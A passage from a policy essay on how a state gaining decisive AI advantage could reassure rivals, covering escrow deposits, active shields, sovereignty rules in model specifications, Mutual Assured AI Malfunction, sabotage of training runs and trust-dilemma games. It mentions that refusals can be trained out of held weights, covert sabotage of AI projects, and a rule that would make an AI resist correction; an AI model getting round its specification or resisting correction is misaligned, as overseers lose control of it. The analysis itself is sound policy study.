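Reducible costs are those that a state pays upfront but can later recover, depending on its conduct. Bomb shelters cost money today but reduce the harm of a future war, so a government that builds them recovers some of the cost if it carries out a threat to fight. For a promise of restraint, the state must instead recover its money by not fighting, most obviously through a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks its word.

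The next table gives an aggressive state's payoff after it has gained its advantage, for a cost of 50 of each kind.

| Kind of cost | If it exploits | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 0 | 0 |
| Sunk | 0 | −50 |
| Installment | 0 | −50 |
| Reducible | 0 | 0 |

After paying a sunk or installment cost, the state is still 50 better off exploiting than holding back, the same as if it had paid nothing. Tied hands and reducible costs remove that advantage. Reducible costs are also more practical, because somebody already holds the money and nobody has to extract a fine from the world's most powerful state. But the deploying state loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway, which would bring its loss from war to 70. It would therefore want a firm assurance from the rival before paying anything.

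Real leaders may not reason like the players in this game. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands changed how Israeli legislators judged another state's resolve. If leaders judge promises the same way, an expensive gesture could reassure a rival even though an aggressive state would have made it too. That would prevent a war today but leave the rival vulnerable later.

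### When a penalty exposes an aggressive state

Patell and Guest found one situation in which a signal separates aggressive states from restrained ones. If the deploying state never uses its advantage, the rival may develop its own powerful AI and catch up. An aggressive state might fear this more than a restrained one would. The game can represent that fear as a loss, r, which only an aggressive state suffers when it holds back.

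Suppose r is 30 and the penalty is 75. An aggressive state that accepts the penalty and then exploits its advantage gets 50 − 75, or −25. If it accepts and holds back, it gets −30. If it refuses and the rival attacks, it gets −20, which is the best of the three. It therefore refuses and the restrained state accepts, so the rival can tell them apart. This requires a penalty of at least G + c, which is 70 here, and an r of at least c, which is 20.

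Gaining this knowledge means fighting a war with every aggressive state. With r at 30, no penalty would make such a state sign and keep its pledge. It would accept any penalty below 70 and then break the pledge, and it would fight rather than accept a higher one. If r were only 10, a penalty of 60 would be enough to make the same state sign and keep its word. No penalty, however large, can therefore restrain an aggressive state that is very afraid of losing its lead.

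### When the stakes or the leaders change

The game treats G and m as fixed, but a power shift would change both. If the deploying state became ten times richer after making its pledge, a fine that would once have hurt it by 50 might hurt it by 5. The gain from domination might also grow, since dominating a richer world is worth more. Good conduct today is weak evidence of how the state would behave after such a shift, because other countries can still constrain it now.

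To represent a type shift, Patell and Guest give a restrained state a probability p of turning aggressive before the advantage arrives. Even a rival that is sure the current government is restrained then waits only if p is at most c/L, which is 20% in the example. This condition is hard to meet over several years. If each change of leadership carried a 10% chance of bringing in an aggressive government, which then stayed aggressive, three changes would raise p to about 27%.

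As the game stands, though, this rule matters only if the penalty is too small to deter the new leaders. A penalty of 50 deters an aggressive government, whether it has always been aggressive or became so last year, unless it values domination at more than 50. A deploying state would therefore do better to increase the penalty for breaking its pledge than to offer proof of good character, since that proof would no longer apply once a new government took over.

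### Rules written into models and laws

Several measures the United States could take soon are of the weaker kind, such as appointing officials with a record of caution about force and keeping up regular talks with its adversaries. Private assurances prove little, because a state can give them just as easily when it doesn't mean them. Talks that continue for years have some value against type shifts, because they give the other side fresh evidence about the people in charge. They also help the United States learn whether its adversaries believe it.

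Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has accepted this principle in both the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model trained on such a rule might refuse to help plan an attack on another country's independence. Government procedures could make the rule harder to remove or bypass by requiring an audit whenever anyone removed it, limiting access to versions without it, and making changes to the specification public.

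Developers cannot yet make models obey their specifications reliably, and users often find ways round them. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply train the refusals out of it. The state that made the promise would hold the weights, or could obtain them, so it could remove the refusals meant to enforce that promise.

A dispute in 2026 showed how a government may react to limits it dislikes. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but the company excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes a senior defence official, Emil Michael, complaining of a policy preference "baked into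 the model through its constitution", Anthropic's term for its specification. A federal judge blocked the label in August, but as MeriTalk noted, she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and it had finished about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate risk designation that the Pentagon had made under a different statute, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

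A company had set the limits, so this did not test a sovereignty rule, and much of the argument was over whether a supplier may tell the military what to do. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract the same day, supposedly with the same restrictions. A government might be more careful to keep a rule it had chosen itself. But a rival would see that the United States can, within months, replace a model it finds too restrictive.

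Domestic law might bind a president more firmly. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, yet presidents have often used force without seeking its approval. They report to Congress within 48 hours and are supposed to stop within 60 days. Government lawyers argued that the 60-day limit did not apply to the 2011 air strikes on Libya because they did not amount to "hostilities". They also argued that the 2018 air strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest propose that Congress insist on consultation before any first strike, which they define as a nuclear or non-nuclear attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

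The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A first strike run by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, which would put it outside that definition. Congress did not pass that bill or the later ones in 2021 and 2023.

A state could also exploit its advantage in secret, for example by manipulating another country's politics. American law requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert action. But he can tell only eight leaders of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, or report afterwards "in a timely fashion". He can keep the full committees uninformed for longer by certifying that the circumstances continue. Congress could set a fixed deadline and close this exception. It could also forbid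 the Pentagon to withhold details of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons from most members of the defence committees.

These reforms would make a pledge politically harder to break at home, though probably not by much, since a Congress that shared the president's ambitions could approve the strike or repeal the law. The reforms might also alarm the people they are supposed to reassure, because a government that suddenly writes rules for AI-derived weapons may appear to be developing them. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but think the reforms are probably worth it.

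### Deposits, shields and automatic punishment

Their more speculative devices are meant to impose a penalty that no later government could avoid. They say the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of these devices today.

In an escrow arrangement, the deploying state hands valuable assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its pledge. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the parties could make it as large as they liked. But if the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait for that date and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the state never needs to take back. The state could house many AI chips in a country over which it has little influence and use them remotely. If the state attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

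It is hard to say how big the deposit should be. Voters might not tolerate one large enough to matter after a power shift, so the parties might have to increase it as the economy grew. They might also use things that AI cannot make more plentiful as the deposit, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive state could also try to recover its deposit by force. If the host destroyed the chips at the first sign of an attack, the state would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking one of them. But the host would be provoking a dominant power on another country's behalf, so its promise to destroy the chips may be no more credible than the original pledge.

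Active shields are weapons with built-in constraints that prevent or limit their use in attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed it in the 1980s. If a weapon can fire only after an enemy has attacked, its owner cannot use it for a first strike. The locks that stop an officer from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, although they leave the government free to launch.

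A rival would have to be sure that the constraints were real, that the owner could not remove them, and that the owner was not building unconstrained replacements. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, because otherwise the owner could attack with its other weapons. And the weapon would have to recognise an attack correctly, even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and the rival might hide a real one to keep it locked.

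A simpler constraint would be easier to trust. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, observes that outsiders can sometimes rely on an automatic mechanism because its workings are unambiguous. A weapon that only has to detect its location has an easier task than one that must determine who started a war. Patell and Guest's example is an American intercontinental missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. Such a missile could not retaliate either, so the constraint would weaken deterrence as well as reassure the adversary.

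Automatic degradation punishes a state for striking first. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts power to a state's vital military data centres if sensors detect that it has attacked. This would provide a penalty that needs no enforcer, as the basic version of the game assumed. The nearest diplomatic precedent is the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, which took effect unless the Security Council voted to stop it. But the rival would gain a great deal by forging the evidence that triggers the switch, and a false alarm could cripple the state's defences. An override would guard against such accidents, yet a dominant state could use it to escape the punishment.

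### Guarantees that outlast one AI system

Active shields are an example of what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that make a pledge very hard or impossible to break. If a rival were certain that such a guarantee worked, it would not worry about a power shift or a type shift. The pledge would not depend on a fine keeping pace with the deploying state's wealth, and new leaders who wanted domination would be unable to achieve it.

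To provide a guarantee about AI itself, developers might keep dangerous abilities out of a model, such as the ability to design new kinds of weapon, or train the model to refuse when its operators ask it to use them. These abilities may appear without being intended as models improve, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Refusals are unreliable for the same reasons that model specifications are. In either case, the rival would need a way to check the known systems and rule out secret ones.

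Ordinary research leaves another gap in the guarantee. A system that refuses to design weapons may still discover a new material or a cheaper way to build drones, and people can use those discoveries to make weapons without its help. To close the gap, the guarantee would have to cover every invention with a military use, which would rule out much of the science that makes the technology worth having.

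The succession problem arises because AI systems already help to build their successors. Suppose the United States convinces China that the current American model will always follow a rule against helping to overpower another state. American engineers then use that model to write training code, design experiments and test prototypes for a more capable model without the rule. None of this work breaks the rule. China's confidence in the old model was justified, but it gives China no assurance about the new one.

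Patell and Guest consider a rule under which a bound system would help build a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. They think this would be extremely hard, since nobody can yet make one generation of systems behave reliably, let alone a long series. Success would also be dangerous, because researchers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this rule would deliberately make part of the system resist correction. A technique that can make respect for sovereignty permanent could also make a dictator's preferences permanent.

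Even a perfect chain would cover only work in which bound systems took part. Engineers could build an unbound successor themselves, or with the help of an older model that never had the rule, and inspecting the bound system would not reveal this. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar problem about AI systems that redesign themselves so that others can read their intentions. Such a system may have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand, however open it becomes.

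### How much reassurance an uncertain rival needs

Patell and Guest accept that none of these devices would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and act aggressively. But they argue that real rivals will be much less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. This argument is informal, because in their game the advantage always arrives.

The game's numbers can illustrate the reply. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 60% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined risk is about 29%, which is above the 20% limit, so the rival attacks. If treaties, laws and deposits lower the last figure from 60% to 40%, the risk falls just below 20% and the rival waits. It still thinks the United States is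 quite likely to abuse its power, but not likely enough to justify a war. In the formal game, where the advantage is certain, the last figure would have to fall to 20%.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give independent reasons to expect states to be patient. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligent AI and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack on a rival's AI programme might fail. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively.

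That would remove the doubts on which Patell and Guest rely. If the rival came to think the advantage was 95% likely to be possible and 95% likely to go to the United States, the measures that had lowered its fear of American intentions to 40% would leave the total risk at 36%. The rival would attack unless that fear fell to about 22%. The deploying state would need to offer much more reassurance at short notice, when it had the least to fear from refusing, and it might not know that more was needed. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that the two sides may judge the balance of power differently. Patell and Guest admit that a state may learn too late that nobody believed its pledge.

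The reply also depends on how the rival would have to stop the deployment. If the rival in the first example would lose 60 instead of 20 from war with a nuclear-armed United States, it would wait even if it were sure of American aggression, because it puts the chance of an American advantage at only 49%. Reassurance would be unnecessary. If it would lose only 5 from sabotage that worked just as well, it would act unless it thought the chance of American aggression was about 10% or less. Few of the proposed measures could create that much trust. Partial reassurance is therefore most useful against attacks that would bring the rival intermediate losses, and least useful against the covert sabotage that a cautious government would probably try first.

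Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect the American lead to be temporary, which they count as favouring restraint. But an American government that expected the same would have a reason to use its lead before losing it. In the special case above, where an aggressive state counted the loss of its lead as 30, no penalty could make it both sign the pledge and keep it.

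## Strategic analysis: how mistrust turns into coercion and escalation

In the formal games, the rival can only attack or wait. A real government that disbelieves a pledge has many options in between, and it would probably start with the least drastic. It could withhold chips from the deploying state, spy on its AI projects, secretly sabotage them and, if all that failed, attack them openly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe most of this sequence in *Superintelligence Strategy* as an escalation ladder, with espionage on the lowest rung and broader hostilities on the highest. Each step may gain the rival time or information, but it also gives the target reasons to act in ways that make its pledge harder to believe.

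### From sanctions to open strikes

Economic pressure usually comes first because it kills no one and a government can reverse it. The obvious target in AI is the supply of advanced chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, so a state that cannot buy chips should fall behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. But a rival can withhold only what it controls, so one that is behind because it lacks chips will have to threaten some other part of the deploying state's trade.

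The target would probably respond by buying chips through intermediaries and learning to make its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the example of a firm in Singapore that obtains chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them to China. Smuggled chips don't appear in any seller's records, so an inspector cannot later be sure of having counted them all. Once the target can do without foreign chips, it no longer fears losing them, so its rival has to threaten something worse.

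A government that cannot check a pledge openly will try to check it secretly. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that spying on most AI companies would take only a "zero-day" exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) for iPhones or the messaging program Slack. Espionage can alarm the government doing the spying, but it can also reassure it. Its spies may find that the feared project is years from success, or they may steal the model weights and let their country catch up at little cost.

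In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the United States faces a dilemma. It cannot keep its lead if adversaries can steal its AI work, but they may attack if they cannot steal it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. Better security at AI companies could therefore remove one of a rival's reasons not to attack.

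The target will want that security anyway, especially if it catches a spy. An intruder who can copy a model's weights can often alter them too, so a developer that finds foreign code on its network may be unable to tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage.

Covert sabotage could easily follow. A recruited or blackmailed insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often and quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect.

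Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the rival but weakens it as a warning, because developers who blame bad luck will train the model again. If they suspect sabotage, they may begin to mistake ordinary faults for attacks, and their government may retaliate for one that never happened.

If covert methods fail, the rival can attack openly, first with cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants and then with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles are probably unnecessary, although no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against a hypersonic missile. Katzke and Futerman explain how a government might still convince itself to use them. Nuclear retaliation by the United States would be as bad for the attacker as American superintelligence, but neither side would want a nuclear war, so the attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war.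 Having suitable non-nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear strike would seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. This reasoning depends on the target also seeing the strike as limited. If the strike only delayed the project, the attacker would have to decide whether to hit many more data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

### Why a threatened project becomes harder to trust

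A state that expects sabotage will protect its AI projects. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, distinguishes three ways to avert an attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or reassure and reward the potential attacker. Protection can undermine reassurance. Moving the work to secret sites, spreading it among many ordinary data centres or putting it underground makes it harder to attack, but also makes it harder for rivals to see whether the state is keeping its pledge. Rivals then have more reason to fear the project and less time to respond to bad news, so they prepare to act earlier and on weaker evidence, which gives the state another reason to hide its work.

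Secrecy can leave a rival little time to negotiate before it must prepare sabotage. Suppose that a forbidden project needs 12 months to yield a decisive gain and that the rival needs three months to prepare effective sabotage. If the project is visible from the start, the rival has nine months to ask questions, negotiate and wait. If the first eight months are hidden, it has only one. If the first ten are hidden, sabotage will come too late unless the rival begins preparing before it has any evidence.

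Hardening a data centre can also give rivals a reason to attack before the work is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost would rise to hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and expanding it later could be prohibitively expensive. The slow construction gives rivals years to notice the project. They can attack while the site is vulnerable or accept that they may soon be unable to. This is the kind of power shift that Powell described. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But under such an agreement, a state would be promising to stay vulnerable to the governments that threaten it.

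Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to work, while also offering public assurances and transparency. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Resilience measures such as guards, spare power supplies and backup copies make an attack less worthwhile without keeping inspectors out. Hiding the sites makes an attack harder too, but it reduces the transparency that Mazarr also wants. A state that wants its pledges believed should therefore prefer protection that its rivals can see.

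Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, favors shortening the ambiguous period before AGI because she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. If he is right, a faster race would probably not stay transparent, because governments under pressure have strong reasons to conceal their progress and their mistakes.

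### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using the fear of sabotage to create stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. If all the major powers know this, none should make such a bid. The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

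*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would act against a state's bid for AI dominance whether or not they expected it to succeed. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, everyone else would be at its mercy. The paper argues that, because sabotage is relatively easy, the leading AI powers are already in a situation of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters each of them from such a bid.

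Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would avoid the commitment problem for a time. A state would not have to believe a rival's promises about how it would use superintelligence, because it could stop the rival from building it. It would also be enforcing the limit while it was still strong enough to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses voluntary pauses, arguing that states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. The paper describes the standoff as unlikely to last for decades and expresses the hope that states will use the time to develop inspections and share the benefits of AI more safely.

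*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

To maintain the standoff, each side must know that the other is ready to attack, and both must understand the escalation ladder. Otherwise, one may mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should improve their cyberweapons so that they don't have to use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities to limit civilian harm if missiles are used. Chips must be kept from extremist groups and reckless regimes, which might not be deterred by the threat of attack.

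States must also be able to tell a rival's bid for dominance from a consumer AI service. This requires them to let rivals see into their own data centres, which is a lot to ask of a state under threat. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. They found that inspection often has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state. MAIM makes this harder, because an inspector who can identify the most important data centre also knows the best target for sabotage.

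### Red lines, detection and the effects of sabotage

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, was an early critique of the proposal, and others followed. One complaint is that states would not know when to act, because no obvious threshold separates a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis added that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

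Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this period at months to years, and that better transparency would let states enforce earlier limits if it proved shorter. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid.

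The comparison with an attack on the power grid is weaker than it looks because under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the rival has to decide before any harm occurs, based on what it thinks is happening inside a research programme. After a grid attack, the president could see the damage before deciding whether the attack had gone too far. People already use AI to help with AI research, and full automation may arrive gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a particular laboratory had reached it.

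AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on reliably monitoring a rival's progress, which is harder than its inventors admit. Rehman and colleagues doubted that intelligence about a rival would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. They feared that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as Mazarr recalls in his later essay.

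Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they say any race to superintelligence carries this risk. They are right that the danger does not depend on anyone adopting MAIM, but they do not show that a deliberate threat of sabotage would reduce it. They also point out that lax security at most AI laboratories makes spying easy, but laboratories that took the threat seriously would presumably improve their security.

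Critics also question what sabotage would achieve. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects are hard to hide or bury because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge buildings that give off a lot of heat. They also think a state that tried to protect everything would fall behind its competitors.

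The two sides partly disagree about what the attacker needs to destroy. A few well-chosen attacks may be enough to ruin one training run. To keep another great power from ever building superintelligence, the attacker must deal with spare data centres, backup copies and researchers who remember how they did the work. The first aim is much more realistic, but an attack that delays the target by only six months has to be repeated, and the target will be better prepared each time.

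On escalation, Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The superpowers were safe because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on states being willing to strike first. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt whether states could identify the attacker or retaliate reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test, because a rival can disable an AI project without waiting to be attacked, and the fear of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it learns who was responsible.

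They also reject the charge from Rehman and colleagues that the threat is "unilateral and coercive". They consider a bid for total dominance the aggressive act and sabotage a form of self-defence, and they expect diplomatic norms to shift towards this view. But it could prevent a war only if both governments shared it. A state that sincerely believed it was building AI for medicine and industry would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

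### Why a threat also needs a promise

Coercion has its own commitment problem, because the target must believe that complying will end the pressure. Suppose a deploying state would lose 20 by accepting limits on its AI and 30 from a rival's sanctions. If the sanctions are sure to end once it complies, it should comply. But if it thinks they may continue, it could lose 50 by complying, so it should comply only if it puts the chance of continued sanctions below one in three.

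Doubling the cost of the sanctions to 60 would raise that limit to two in three, so harsher pressure can make up for some mistrust. But harsher pressure may also increase mistrust by convincing the target that its rival wants to ruin it no matter what it does.

Rehman and colleagues, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, noticed an extreme version of this problem in MAIM. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad for the state, it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails, and even a perfectly credible assurance would not change its mind.

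Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is to tie the threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that the target could comply and keep most of its AI industry. This makes compliance easier to accept, but the target has to rely more on the rival's promise to leave the permitted work alone. Once the target has stopped its most advanced project, it may be weaker than it would have been, and the rival may be tempted to demand another concession. A power shift could therefore undermine the rival's assurance in the same way as the deploying state's original pledge.

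Covert sabotage damages this assurance in another way. If a rival has secretly interfered with training runs before, its target cannot easily tell whether the next failure is an accident or a broken promise, so even a rival that has stopped completely may be unable to prove it.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He accepts that they trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone, but sees them as a base for further measures. Mueller also includes rewards, such as technology-sharing agreements, which give a rival something to lose by attacking. The rival could lift some sanctions as the deploying state opens some facilities, so that neither has to risk everything at once on the other's word. Such small steps take time, however, which a fast race might not allow.

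### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* disputes an assumption behind the arguments for threats, that states will want to race unless somebody stops them. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that under these assumptions racing is extremely dangerous, because rivals may attack, developers may lose control of the system, and the few people who command it could overthrow democracy at home.

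They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The following illustrative payoffs produce a trust dilemma.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

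Suppose a state's payoff is 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Holding back is therefore better only if p is more than two-thirds. Two governments that both want restraint will race if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back.

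Katzke and Futerman's own figures give more reason for hope. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. The worse a race would be compared with shared restraint, the less trust a state needs, so they believe that even quite imperfect inspection could be enough.

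The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it rises from 3 to 3.9, the required confidence rises from 67% to about 95%. If it rises to 5, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing even when it is certain that the other side will hold back.

Inspection can solve a trust dilemma by itself, because a state that sees its rival holding back has no wish to cheat. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a treaty would need little enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection would not remove the temptation to cheat, and Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment between states could do so if their survival were at stake.

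### Which game fits

Leaders' beliefs about the dangers of racing largely determine which game they are playing. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it regards as just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would build. It would hold back only if it believed the chance of China building one was below 10%, and if it also valued dominance for its own sake, that chance would have to be lower still.

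Governments may also accept more risk than their scientists would. During the Manhattan Project, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control because they consider defeat by a rival worse.

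The payoffs could also change over time. A government might see little to gain from racing alone while the technology is immature and its risks are poorly understood. Years later, its engineers may say that they have solved the control problem and are months from success. The payoff for racing alone could then rise from 3 to 5 without any change of leadership. One such government is enough to spoil an agreement, because the other will race too if it learns of the change.

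The threat of sabotage can turn the game back into a trust dilemma. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but the other side has a 50% chance of disrupting the project, in which case each side gets 2, as if both had raced. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 on average, and holding back alone is worth 1. Holding back makes sense again for a side that is at least two-thirds confident the other will do the same. If sabotage works less than a third of the time, it does not restore the trust dilemma. The strongest argument for MAIM is that threats could make a voluntary agreement possible in this way. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, which would lower the payoffs for both sides.

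A single choice between racing and holding back is also a simplification. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. When the choice is spread over many stages, each side risks less by trusting too much at any one of them. The trust dilemma probably better describes an early, gradual race with good information. As one side approaches a lead that it expects to keep, the prisoner's dilemma becomes more plausible.

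### Would a rival really go to war?

Delaney, though a critic of MAIM, treats preventive war as a serious risk. He thinks that if only one country built superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, so some of its rivals might prefer to go to war before that happened. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war and judge the probability low in absolute terms.

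These views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival's leaders become convinced they are about to lose their independence, and a 30% chance that they would then attack. The overall chance of war is 3%. One analyst could reasonably call that low, while another could call it serious because the war might be nuclear.

Delaney differs from Burdette and Demelash on how firmly leaders would come to believe, in advance, that AI was about to give their opponent a decisive and lasting advantage. Delaney's argument starts with a rival that expects this, while Burdette and Demelash treat it as a condition, asking what would follow if "technology futurists are right". Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, summarizes the answer given in a later RAND version of their paper as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" in his newsletter *Import AI 430*.

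In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney himself gives reasons why a rival might not believe it. He shares Fearon's doubt that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, and says a sudden jump in capabilities would be surprising after fairly steady progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its benefits taking years to arrive. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. The evidence so far therefore favours Burdette and Demelash's estimate, but would support it much less if one visible breakthrough changed what Chinese or American leaders expected.

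Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI has less need to guess what the technology is worth, and it may have better weapons to protect its lead. The attacker would then be the state that deployed AGI, so a pledge that only limited how it used its own AI would leave much of the danger in place. Its rivals would also need a promise that it would let them catch up.

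Clark concludes that if leaders are more likely to consider preventive war when they believe in powerful AI, then explaining the technology to them could make war more likely. He notes, though, that most people would find it crazy not to inform them.

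## Experiments, war games and simulations

Analysts disagree about whether a rival would attack over AI largely because they disagree about how leaders would act on a fear that no leader has yet had. Experimenters can put people in a situation with the same structure and observe what they do. Participants are usually students or members of the public with little at stake, so the results are better evidence about why bargains fail than about how often governments would fight.

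### Bargaining games with shifting power

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) turned Fearon's model of a rising and a declining state into a game for pairs of students. In each round, a pair had one point, worth $1, to divide. The student playing the rising state made an offer, which the other accepted or rejected. Rejection stood for war. Both students lost 0.2 points, and a computer drew a winner, who took the whole point in that round and every later one. All the students knew that the rising state had a 30% chance of winning the draw in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on.

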